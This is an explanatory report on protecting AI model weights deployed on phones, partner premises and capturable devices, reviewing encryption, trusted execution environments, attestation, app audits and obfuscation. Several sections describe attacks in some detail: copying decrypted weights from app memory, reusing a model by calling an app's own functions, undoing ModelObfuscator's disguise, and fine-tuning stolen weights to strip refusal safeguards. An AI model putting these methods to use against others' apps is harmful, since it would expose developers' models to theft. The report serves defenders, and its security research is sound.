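# Protecting AI model weights on devices, at the edge and with partners

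## Where model weights go and who can reach them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture sets the order of those operations and the weights supply the numbers, so together they make up a trained model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a usable copy can run, change or sell the model. The developer may never find out.

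The simplest way to keep model weights safe is to keep them in the developer's data centers and have customers send requests over the network. But a phone app may have to work without a connection, the law may require a bank to keep its data in its own building, and a drone may lose its radio link. In these cases, the developer sends the weights to where they will be used, and someone else controls the machine that holds them.

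### What a copy is worth

A model's weights hold the result of nearly everything that went into making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, points out that reproducing them from scratch takes computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models in the memory of graphics processors, notes that a competitor with the file can serve the model at negligible marginal cost.

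Theft of model weights creates a safety risk as well as a commercial loss. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning (further training on a few chosen examples) can remove those safeguards while leaving the model's abilities intact. A thief with the weights can therefore produce and share an unrestricted version of the model, rather than relying on clever prompts that might each get one bad answer.

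How often model weights are stolen or leaked depends on which models one counts. In a discussion of leading companies' closed models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. For phone apps, by contrast, *SoK*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) of attacks on AI that runs on phones, lists a series of tools that researchers have used to extract models from real apps.

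Larger weight files take longer to transfer. A file's size in bits is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each is 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes (GB), and takes about 32 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. At 8 bits per weight, the same model is 8 GB and takes about a minute. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each is 1 terabyte (TB) and takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, the largest models in 2025 had between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights.

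RAND counted the size of weight files as an advantage for defenders, who can watch for a terabyte leaving a data center and block it. Size does hinder some thieves. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who has broken into a server and reached the unencrypted weights but cannot physically enter the building to copy them. This intruder has to smuggle the weights out in the model's replies to fake user accounts, and a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. But size protects a model only where outgoing data is limited and monitored. It does not protect a model on a phone, because the developer has already delivered the whole file to the potential thief. Phones have at most about 24 GB of memory, so the models on them are small, which also makes them the quickest to copy.

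### Four settings

Custody of a model depends on who holds the weights, who holds the keys that decrypt them, and who can administer the machines that run them. These differ across four settings, which the table lists from most to least developer control.

| Setting | Who owns the hardware | Who administers it | Can the developer still revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The provider | The provider, or the developer on rented machines | Yes, by withholding the keys or ending the service |
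| Customer's premises | The customer or a supplier | The customer, or a supplier working on site | Yes, as long as the machines must fetch keys from outside |
| Consumer device | The user | The user and the maker of the operating system | Only for future downloads and updates |
| Machine an enemy may capture | The operator, until capture | The operator, then the enemy | No, unless the machine erases its keys in time |

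The safety of model weights in the cloud depends on who can log in to the machines, which the provider's name alone does not show. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Claude in two ways. On its Bedrock service, AWS operates the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other service, where Anthropic operates that software and AWS handles logins and billing.

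When a model runs on a customer's premises, its weights are in a building that the developer doesn't control. The customer may run everything, or may only supply space and power while a cloud company deploys and operates the machines. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes the second arrangement for Claude. If the machines have to request a key from the developer's server every time they start, the developer can revoke access by refusing the next request. If the site is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the outside, the keys must be kept on site and nobody can withhold them remotely.

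The user of a consumer device, such as a phone or laptop that carries Google's small Gemini Nano model, can install any software and spend as long as they like on extracting the weights. An app's developer can withdraw the app or stop updating it, but copies already installed keep working. A military drone or a vehicle starts out with a more trusted operator, but if it is lost, whoever obtains it may have a laboratory, a budget and perhaps several captured units to practice on.

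In all four settings, revocation cuts off only future access. Developers cannot recall a decrypted copy that someone has already made.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can restore it. It works well for weights at rest, on a disk or in a phone's storage, and for weights in transit over a network. Cossack Labs' *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps* describes a typical scheme that covers both. The server encrypts each model with a separate key. The phone generates a temporary public and private key and sends the public one to the server, which uses it to encrypt the model's key. Only that phone can then recover the model's key and open the file. The phone encrypts the model again before storing it. Someone who intercepts the download or copies the stored file cannot read the weights without the keys.

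Encryption leaves a gap when the app uses the model. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes data in use as a third state, alongside data at rest and in transit, and the one with the newest protections. The processor has to multiply the weights by the inputs, and it needs the decrypted numbers to do so. Homomorphic encryption allows computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. So a readable copy of the weights has to be in memory while the model runs.

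Attackers wait for an app to decrypt its model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for protecting language models on phones, notes that even when app makers encrypt their model files, anyone who can read the app's memory can get the decrypted weights. Huang and colleagues describe tools that run the app, let it decrypt its own model, find the right region of memory and save its contents.

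Encrypting the file still helps. Huang and colleagues distinguish between reaching a model and recovering it. Someone who obtains a file in an unusual format, under a custom encryption scheme, can't yet run the model. Encryption forces the attacker to go after the model in memory instead of on disk, which takes more skill and more access, though how much more depends on the attacker.

### Four attackers

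The weakest attacker worth planning for is an app user with ordinary tools, who can install the app, unpack it and extract any model stored in plain form. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks among the more practical ones because the attacker works on their own copy of the app and doesn't need access to a victim's phone.

Someone who controls the device's operating system has more access than an app user. The operating system manages the memory of every ordinary program, so that person can read the weights as soon as an app decrypts them. Phone owners can gain this control by "jailbreaking" or "rooting" their phones, which removes the maker's restrictions. On a consumer device, the app user and the person who controls the operating system may well be the same person. In a data center, an administrator of the host machine has similar power.

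Someone who can open the hardware can reach the weights without going through the operating system. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes a physical attacker who reads and writes the memory chips without restriction and tampers with the signals between components. In the most sophisticated cases, the attacker also extracts secrets from inside the processor. This is the attacker to assume for any device an enemy may capture and for any server in a building the developer has no reason to trust.

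An insider at a partner may need no special skill, because the job already comes with access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a hypothetical case in which an intruder takes over the model owner's administrator account with a cloud provider, whose key service holds the decryption keys. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy that governs who may decrypt them, and decrypts them. An employee who already has such rights could do the same without breaking in.

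ANSSI also lists the chip's manufacturer and its suppliers, who might copy the secret keys at the factory. A developer can do little about them beyond choosing whose chips to trust, and every hardware defense depends on that trust.

### Trusted execution environments, attestation and hardware-bound keys

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The common version on phones is Arm's TrustZone. Wang and colleagues explain that it gives the processor a secure and a non-secure state, and that a hardware controller blocks the non-secure state from certain regions of memory. The phone's normal operating system and apps run in the non-secure state, while a minimal second operating system and a few trusted programs run in the secure one. Even a user who has rooted the phone can't access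 a model that stays in secure memory. However, TrustZone doesn't encrypt that memory, and Wang and colleagues' design doesn't address physical attacks on it.

Server processors usually go further and keep data encrypted in memory. According to ANSSI, the processor decrypts data as it arrives from memory, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts the result before writing it back. Running a workload this way, so that the machine's operator can't read it, is called confidential computing.

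A developer hundreds of miles away still has to know that the machine is doing this. Attestation is the answer to that. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE, adds details such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the result with a key that the chipmaker has vouched for. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the approved software should have. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the decryption key depends on this check:

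1. The program in the TEE sends its signed attestation, together with a temporary public key, to a key server.
2. The key server verifies the attestation and encrypts the model's key with that public key.
3. The program recovers the model's key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

Attestation proves which program is running, but an approved program can still have a bug that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the model owner and the service provider to be able to inspect the program's source code.

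The alternative to a key server is a hardware-bound key, which is generated by a chip or tied to it and is not meant to leave it. The encrypted file then can't be decrypted if it is copied to another machine. The choice between the two depends partly on how much the developer needs to be able to revoke access. A key server can refuse requests, but the device has to be able to reach it. A hardware-bound key works offline, so it may keep working after the developer wants it to stop.

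These mechanisms protect best against an attacker who controls the operating system and are weaker against one who has physical possession of the machine. ANSSI notes that chipmakers explicitly exclude physical attacks from those their products are meant to resist. The agency also considers confidential computing insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack, but still recommends it as an extra layer. Gekker and colleagues similarly consider TEEs insufficient against the most capable attackers. They propose a dedicated tamper-resistant device for weights, which they expect to be several years from production.

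### Extraction and imitation

An attacker with white-box access can inspect the weights and the values inside the network, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Extraction means obtaining the weights, or a close reconstruction of them, from where a machine stores or runs them. All the defenses above aim to prevent extraction and limit attackers to black-box access.

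An attacker with only black-box access to a model can still ask it a large number of questions, collect the answers and train a new model on them, a technique known as distillation. The resulting surrogate model performs nearly as well as the original, though its weights are different. *MirageNet* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on devices, treats this as the attack that remains once protection works. Gekker and colleagues also say that the outputs of their tamper-resistant device reveal information about the model even if the weights never leave it, and they call preventing this an open problem for many uses.

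Protecting the weight file cannot stop an attacker from imitating the model by asking it questions, as any customer can. A developer who runs the model as an online service can limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns, but this is much harder when the model runs offline on the attacker's own phone. Hiding the weights is therefore useful only to the extent that a thief would gain more from the file than from asking questions. If imitation is easy and the surrogate is nearly as good as the original, elaborate protection of the file adds little security.

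Someone protecting a model can start with the weakest attacker, by checking how a mobile app stores its model and whether an ordinary user can read it. They can then consider defenses in rising order of effort: encrypting and disguising the model in software, tying it to the device's hardware, and splitting it between secure hardware, the device and the cloud. Models that people have copied out of browsers and operating systems show how well such defenses work in real products, and what an attacker can do with a copy determines how much defense is worthwhile. Vehicles, robots and weapons need separate treatment because they can be captured, and cloud providers and customers' premises need it because the people who work there may be able to reach the weights. The developer can then decide which models to ship and how far to expect their weights to stay secret.

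## Checking how a mobile app stores its model

A mobile app is installed from a package, an archive that holds its code, its images and, in many apps that run AI on the phone, the model. Anyone who can install the app can open the archive. Researchers have opened thousands of these archives to see how many contain a model that a user could copy. The share they report as protected ranges from 0.25% to almost 75%, mostly because the studies looked at different apps and counted different things as protection.

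### How an audit works

Auditors start with static analysis, which means examining an app's files without running it. Most developers run neural networks with a framework such as Google's TensorFlow Lite or Apple's Core ML, and the framework leaves recognizable text in the app's compiled code. An auditing program searches for that text to find apps that run models on the phone, which these studies call machine-learning apps. It then looks for the model files, but many developers don't use the framework's usual file endings. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 machine-learning apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention, so their program also used folder names.

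The auditor then has to decide whether a file is readable. One way is to try loading it, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) does to confirm that a suspected model is a model. But a file may fail to load because it is encrypted or because its format is unfamiliar, and the auditor can't tell which from this test.

Sun and colleagues measured entropy instead, meaning how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, the entropy is

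H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A file's byte entropy is 0 if it repeats a single byte value and 8 if it uses all 256 values equally often. Encryption makes data look random, so encrypted files score close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so the program excluded them by file type.

If a file is encrypted, the auditor moves on to dynamic analysis, which means running the app and looking for the decrypted model in memory. Sun and colleagues' program copied large blocks of the app's memory, by default just before the app freed them, when the full model was sure to be there. It identified a model by words that almost every model file contains, such as the names of layer types, or by finding a block exactly the size of the encrypted file.

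A program can do the static part in seconds per app. The dynamic part needs a person to register, find the feature that uses the model and run it, and the team allowed two hours for each app. So audits test tens of thousands of apps for encryption but only a few dozen for whether the encryption protects the model.

### The first large audit

Later work usually cites the study that Sun and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They collected 46,753 Android apps, of which 12,711 came from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the apps collected, 1,468 ran models on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

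The share of apps with unprotected models was 41% overall but varied widely between stores. On Google Play, only 26% of machine-learning apps protected their models, against 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The overall figure mostly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps. For Google Play, the better starting guess from this study is that about three in four machine-learning apps left their models unprotected.

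The gap between stores probably has more to do with suppliers than with app developers. Many of the Chinese apps bought face-recognition software from companies such as SenseTime, which sell a ready-made kit with the model inside and have good reason to encrypt it. More than 79% of the apps using SenseTime's framework had protected models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow. Only 22% of the protected models were unique to one app, and a single model for checking that a live person is in front of the camera appeared in 81 apps. In many cases, then, the vendor decided to protect the model, not the app's developer.

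The result is worse when counting models instead of apps, since one app may contain several models. The paper reports that 4,254 of 6,522 models were unprotected, which is 65%, although it gives the percentage as 77%.

The researchers then tried to extract encrypted models from 82 apps. They chose 23 at random from the Google Play apps that seemed to use encryption, and picked 59 Chinese apps for variety and because their models were popular. Most attempts ended before the researchers could test any protection. Some apps required a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account before they would run the model, and others would not install on the test phones. The model ran in 29 apps, and the researchers got a readable copy from 18 of them.

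The paper gives this success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. Across all 82 apps, the rate is 22%. The 62% figure is more useful for judging the encryption, because registration would not have stopped a thief with a local bank account. Still, 29 apps is a small sample, and it leans toward apps whose AI features are easy to reach.

Those 18 successes affected 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection. Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the researchers still found the models in memory. In 12 of the 15 extractions the paper details, they captured the model as the app was about to release the memory, so the app had not wiped the model first.

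They also told 12 major vendors about the leaks, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, another had not realized how much harm a leak could do, and two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks. The fifth, whose models were encrypted, began working on stronger protection.

To estimate what a thief gains, Sun and colleagues added up the cost of building a comparable model: $9,000 to label a database of 750,000 face images, $725,000 for five engineers for a year, and $38,040 for storage and computing, or $772,040 in all. Salaries make up 94% of that, so the total depends mostly on the guess that the work would take five engineers a year. A thief who would otherwise have bought a license saves less, since the vendor Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use. The researchers also suggested that vendors could lose millions as customers moved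 to cheaper rivals, but they called their financial analysis subjective and had no data from a real leak.

### Running a model without decrypting it

An attacker may be able to use a model without extracting its file. An app that encrypts its model must also contain everything required to use it: the means of getting the key, the code that decrypts the file, and the code that prepares an input and interprets the output. In *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues built a tool that leaves all of this in the app and lets an attacker use it to run the model.

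Their example is a finance app that lets customers log in with their faces. The app checks the license for its face-recognition software, loads the model, passes it a photo and gets back a result. A few high-level functions in the app's code start all of these steps. The tool finds those functions by working backward from the compiled library that runs the model, then works out the order in which the app calls them and what inputs each one takes. It then runs the real app on a phone and calls the functions itself, with the attacker's photo in place of the customer's. The license check succeeds because the license is genuine. If the model is encrypted, the app decrypts it as usual, and the attacker never learns the key or the file format.

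The attacker never obtains the weights, so this isn't extraction, although Ren and colleagues describe it as stealing the model. The attacker gets black-box access with no limit on queries. They can't fine-tune the model, and they can't move it into their own product without including the original app. But they can run the app on a server and offer its model to others as a free service, which is one of the attacks the researchers had in mind. They can also collect as many answers as they like to train a surrogate model.

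The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 82.73%. To count as a success, it had to return the same result as the app did in normal use. Success varied with how the app stored its model:

| How the app stored its model | Apps tested | Apps reused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in a standard format | 401 | 68% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 45% |
| Custom format that common tools can't read | 1,025 | 92% |

Encryption seems to have made some difference, but 85 apps is a small sample and the paper does not show that encryption caused the failures. When the researchers examined 50 failed apps, they attributed the failures mostly to the limits of their own analysis tools. Custom formats gave no protection against reuse, as expected, because the attack never reads the file. Renaming the functions in an app's code to make it harder to follow didn't help either. The tool succeeded on 88% of the apps that did this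 and 76% of those that didn't.

The selection of the 1,511 apps also favored the tool. Ren and colleagues began with 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021 and identified 2,207 that seemed to run models on the phone. They then installed and ran each one, and dropped those that crashed, contained garbled code or offered no relevant feature. The tool also depends on common software being able to unpack the app, so the study leaves out the most heavily protected apps. Developers who protect their apps that heavily are probably more likely to protect their models as well. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-defended apps, but it does show that reuse works on ordinary ones.

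### iPhone apps

Apple encrypts the apps in its store, which makes them harder to collect and open. Hu, Huang and colleagues published the first study of models in iPhone apps, *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, in 2023. They gathered 2,907 apps and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them.

That proportion is too high to describe the App Store as a whole. The researchers found models in 8% of the 2,312 apps they took from the lists of top free apps. They also added 205 apps found by searching for features that usually need a model, of which 20% contained one, and 390 apps whose Android versions already contained a model, of which 27% did.

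The study can't show what share of models are encrypted either. To remove false alarms, Hu and colleagues kept only the models that loaded and made predictions on random data, so they would not have counted an encrypted model that their software couldn't load.

The researchers found that 37% of the models whose framework they could confirm used Apple's Core ML. They treated these as "gray-box" models, meaning that an outsider can see the structure but not the weights. They assumed this and did not test it by trying to extract the weights. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, by the security company Securing, explains that developers can encrypt Core ML models with a key from Apple's server, and that Apple's copy-protection system decrypts them.

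The researchers looked for the same model elsewhere rather than attacking the iPhone version. In 62 cases, an app's Android version contained a model with the same structure and weights as its Core ML model, stored in a TensorFlow Lite file that anyone could read. Protection on the iPhone could not keep those weights secret, because the developer had published them on the other platform. Hu and colleagues used such Android copies to craft images that fooled the iPhone models.

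### Seven million Android apps

In the largest audit, Li, Dang and colleagues searched 7,259,232 apps in AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps, and identified 56,682 that used AI (*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Journal of Systems and Software, 2024). Nearly a quarter of those AI apps relied on cloud services, so they might have no model on the phone.

Li and colleagues applied the same entropy test as Sun and colleagues, with the same threshold of 7.99, and counted only 520 models as encrypted, or 0.25% of those they found. To check the test, they tried to open 50 of the flagged files, and none would open. This suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many protected models the test missed, such as those in a custom format or only partly encrypted. In a trial, their search for AI apps raised no false alarms but missed 37 of 225 AI apps. They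 did not try to extract anything.

They also compared the models with 90 public ones from a Google repository and found exact copies in 175 apps, often under a new name. A developer has no reason to encrypt weights that anyone can download. The true number of apps with public models is surely higher, since the comparison covered only 90 models and a single changed byte was enough to prevent a match. All of these audits count public models that developers left open as unprotected, so they overstate how many secrets are exposed. None of them reports how many models worth protecting had no protection, which is the figure an owner would most like to know.

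### Why the rates don't form a trend

The four studies use the same words for different things:

| Study | Apps | What counted as protected | Share protected | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 on Android, mostly from Chinese stores | Entropy above 7.99 | 59% of apps | A readable model in memory: 18 of 29 apps |
| Hu and colleagues | 334 on iPhone | Core ML format, presumed to hide the weights | 37% of models | Extraction not attempted |
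| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 from Google Play | Encrypted, or in a custom format | 73% of apps | The app's own code returns the right answer: 1,250 apps |
| Li and colleagues | 56,682 on Android, 89% from Google Play | Entropy above 7.99 | 0.25% of models | Extraction not attempted |

The share of apps that count as protecting their models can depend heavily on how a study defines protection. Ren and colleagues report that 68% of the apps they studied used custom formats and under 6% used encryption. They count both as protection, so by their definition nearly three-quarters of the apps protected their models. If only encryption counts, as in Sun and colleagues' study, under 6% did.

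The closest to a fair comparison between these two studies is the share of Google Play apps using encryption, which was 26% in the earlier study and 5.6% in the later one. The difference doesn't establish that developers had given up on encryption, because Sun and colleagues collected new and trending apps, while Ren and colleagues took the most installed ones and removed those their tools couldn't handle. The earlier figure also rests on only 47 apps and is somewhat too high, because of the 23 the researchers examined closely, two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

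The success rates of 62% and 83% don't show that attacks improved, either, because they measure different things. The first is the share of apps whose weights were extracted, and the second is the share whose models an outsider managed to query. On encrypted models, the later tool succeeded less often than the earlier one.

Later papers tend to drop these distinctions. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, lists 41%, 66% and 82.73% side by side and presents the last as a share of models, although it is a share of apps. In the 2021 study, most of the apps used encryption but most of the models had none, yet Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that most apps leave their models completely unprotected.

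The figures are also old, and none of the four can show how developers store models today. Ren and colleagues' apps date from September 2021, Li and colleagues' data run to 2021, and Hu and colleagues finished collecting in September 2022.

### Apps that carry language models

Phone apps have changed much since then. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running language models securely on phones, notes that developers increasingly build such models into their apps. However, no published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how these apps store the weights.

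The nearest study is *LM-Scout* (2025), which examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 (70%) did not properly keep outsiders from using the model. In many cases the researchers could automatically produce a script that gave an attacker unrestricted access. But *LM-Scout* studied access to models, including models on servers, and did not count how many apps would let someone copy the weights. It is closer to Ren and colleagues' work on reuse than to an audit of storage.

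The older rates are a poor guide to language models. The largest model that Sun and colleagues list as extracted was 20 megabytes, while a language model can take up several gigabytes. An app is likely to download a model that large after installation, so an auditor who only opens the package would find a framework but no model. Sun and colleagues already found 109 such apps in their study.

Many of the language models on phones are also open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, so their original weights are already public. Only what a developer has added by fine-tuning is worth protecting. An audit of these apps would have to find the downloaded files and then separate the developer's own weights from the public ones, which none of the existing methods was built to do.

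### Checking one's own app

An app's owner can check how it stores its models much better than an outside auditor can, because the owner knows which models the app contains and can make every feature run. The owner starts by listing the models in the version that users receive, including those inside software bought from other companies and those the app downloads later. The owner then notes whether each one is public, licensed or their own. Public models need no secrecy. For licensed models, the owner should also check where the license is kept, because Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same license, and apps generally shipped the license file without protecting it.

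The owner can then open the package as a stranger would and try to load each file with standard tools. If a model loads, any user can copy it. If it doesn't, an entropy test helps show whether it is encrypted or just in an unusual format. Passing this check means someone who only has the file can't easily read it. The check doesn't show where the key is, and if the key is in the same package, a patient attacker will find it.

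Older releases and other platforms need the same check. Li and colleagues compared successive versions of 4,818 apps and found that the models had changed in only 46%. Archives such as AndroZoo keep old versions, so a developer who adds encryption in a new release may be protecting weights that are still readable in an old one. If the weights are already public, only a retrained model can be kept secret.

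Next, the testers run each AI feature on a phone that the owner fully controls. They look for readable weights in the app's memory, both while the model is running and after it has finished. They will almost certainly find some while it is running, unless the app runs its model in a TEE. Weights that remain afterward are a fault that the developer can fix by wiping the memory. Wiping gives an attacker less time, but anyone who reads the memory while the model is running can still copy it.

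Finding nothing in memory is weak evidence that a model is safe. Sun and colleagues failed on 11 apps whose models had run, which they blamed on the limits of their simple methods. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on marking models so that owners can recognize stolen copies, used the same approach on several real apps. It notes that developers often write their own decryption code, which makes it hard to list in advance every function worth watching. A test that watches the wrong functions will miss an exposed model.

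The last check is for reuse. The owner tries to call the functions that run the model without logging in or going through the app's normal sequence of screens, and sees whether they still return correct answers. An app can pass every test of its files and memory and still fail this one. An outsider can then use the model as much as they like, even if the owner improves the file's encryption.

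## Encrypting and disguising a model in software

An owner who finds a readable model in their app usually starts by encrypting the file. Encryption hides the weights from anyone who opens the package or copies the phone's storage. It adds almost nothing to the file's size and takes time only when the app loads the model. How well it protects the weights depends mostly on where the developer stores the key.

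### Where the key can live

The simplest place for the key is inside the app. The model then works offline from the first launch, but everyone who downloads the model downloads the key too. A developer can split the key into pieces and scatter them through the code, which makes the key slower to find. But the app still has to reassemble the key, and anyone who follows its steps can read it.

If the key is on the developer's server instead, a thief can't decrypt the model with the package alone, and the server can require a login and refuse suspicious accounts. But the developer has to keep a server running, and users have to connect at least once. A thief with an ordinary account and a phone they control will still receive the key, unless the phone's hardware can prove what software it is running.

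Apple's developer talk *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) describes how Apple issues encryption keys for models in its Core ML format. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends the developer a copy, which Xcode uses to encrypt the model. When the app first loads the model on a user's device, the operating system fetches the key and stores it, so later loads work offline. The file stays encrypted, and the decrypted model exists only in memory. The developer doesn't need to write decryption code or run a server.

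Apple's current documentation, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, gives the same basic method. But InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes a successor to Core ML that Apple announced at its developer conference in June 2026. Anyone starting a new app should therefore check what protection the new framework offers.

Dawid Pastuszak, a consultant at Securing, published a test of Core ML's encryption in January 2026. He worked out how Apple encrypts the model file but couldn't get the key, because Apple had heavily disguised the code that requests it and retrieves it from the device's storage. So he attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to an app that was using its model. He then called the prediction functions directly with his own inputs, which gave him black-box access without the key or the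 weights. He did not report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so his test doesn't show whether Apple's scheme would stop that.

Apple's scheme can also cause compatibility problems. In *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer reported that an encrypted model loaded on laptops with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but failed on a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel chip. The unencrypted version loaded on all of them.

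Wherever the key comes from, the app has to decrypt the model to run it, so an attacker who controls the phone can try to copy it from memory. In a pilot study for *THEMIS*, researchers tried Sun and colleagues' method of doing this on several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to use the model. In other cases the method missed the developer's own decryption code. The researchers fixed the first problem by recording the missing descriptions as the app ran, but found no general fix for the second.

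### Disguising the model

Encryption leaves a normal model in memory, in a format that attackers know. Obfuscation tries to make that copy less useful. A model file lists the network's layers, which are the successive steps of its calculation, along with their types, weights and connections. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool that disguises this list for TensorFlow Lite models in five ways:

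- It gives every layer a random name. A layer of type "Conv2D", which scans an image for patterns, might become "Tozwyu", and two layers of the same type get different names.
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into compiled code. The file no longer shows that a layer computes Y = σ(WᵀX + b), where W and b are its weights, X is its input and σ is a simple fixed function. It shows only Y = g(X), for some unknown g.
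- It writes false sizes for each layer's output.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds false layers that have no effect on the answer.

The tool also builds a modified version of the TensorFlow Lite library that can interpret the random names and ignores the false information. The app includes both the disguised model and this library.

The researchers tested ten models, the largest of them about 66 megabytes (MB). On 1,000 random inputs, each disguised model gave exactly the same outputs as the original. With 20 false layers and 20 false connections, the models ran about 1% slower and used about 20% more memory. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the library grew enough to increase storage overall by 3.2 to 59.8 MB, roughly 60% to 120% of each model's original size. If the same proportion held for a 4 GB language model, the disguise would take up another 2.4 to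 4.8 GB on the phone.

ModelObfuscator protects against someone who has the model file and ordinary tools for reading or converting it. It works less well at hiding the overall structure of a large network. Adding 30 false layers and 30 false connections lowered the average similarity between the original and disguised structures to 0.67, where 1 means identical, but the largest model stayed at 0.92. Because the disguised model and its library still work together, a thief may be able to copy both into another app without understanding either.

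### Undoing the disguise

A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, showed how to remove the disguise. The library must still find the right code for every layer, whatever the layer's name. TensorFlow Lite is open source, so an attacker knows where the library loads a layer's weights and can record them there as the model runs. To find the false layers, the attack replaces each layer in turn with one that just passes its input along. If the final answer doesn't change, the layer was false. The attack then works out the types of the real layers from their inputs and outputs. This took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

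The researchers' reply to their own attack was to keep some of the weights disguised even while the model runs. DynaMO multiplies one layer's weights by a number a and divides a later layer's weights by a. For two simple layers,

(W₂/a)(aW₁x + ab₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

so the answer is unchanged. Suppose the input is 5 and the weights are 3 and 2, which gives 30. With a = 0.5 the weights become 1.5 and 4, and the answer is still 30. Real networks have steps between layers that cut off negative or very large values, and the researchers prove that the trick survives a common version of these if a is between 0 and 1 and an added layer repeats the cut-off. DynaMO also uses its false layers to undo some of the scaling. They now affect the answer, so replacing them no longer gives them away.

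The averages for the ten models were:

| | Original | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per 1,000 inputs on a phone | 73.9 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Memory used (MB) | 58.4 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Weights the attack recovered | All readable in the file | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Layer types the attack identified | All readable in the file | 98.39% | 57.60% |

DynaMO adds little overhead, but the fall to 52.52% probably overstates the protection. Zhou and colleagues counted weights as recovered only if they matched the originals to within 0.0001, and a thief doesn't need the originals. The scaled weights and added layers still give the right answers when run together, so someone who copies all of them has a working model. The attack the researchers tested would have struggled to do this because it misidentified so many layer types, but they designed it for the older disguise and did not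 test an attacker who knew how DynaMO works.

According to Huang and colleagues, all obfuscation of this kind has the same limit. No matter how a developer hides the structure and weights, the app has to combine them into the original function to get an answer, and an attacker can observe this.

### Private formats and compiled models

A developer can also store the model in a private format, which defeats the usual conversion tools. This mainly takes engineering time, because the developer has to maintain both the format and the code that reads it. That code is in the app, so a patient attacker can study it. A private format also doesn't prevent Ren and colleagues' method of reuse, which never reads the file.

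The developer can go further and remove the model file by turning the model into program code. There is then no model file to find, and the developer can protect the code with the usual methods. Zhou and Grundy (2024), in *Model-less Is the Best Model*, built a tool that turns a model into a C++ program that does only that model's calculations. They report that this also makes the model faster, since the app no longer has to read and interpret a model file. Compilers such as TVM and GLOW, whose main purpose is speed, similarly turn a network into machine code.

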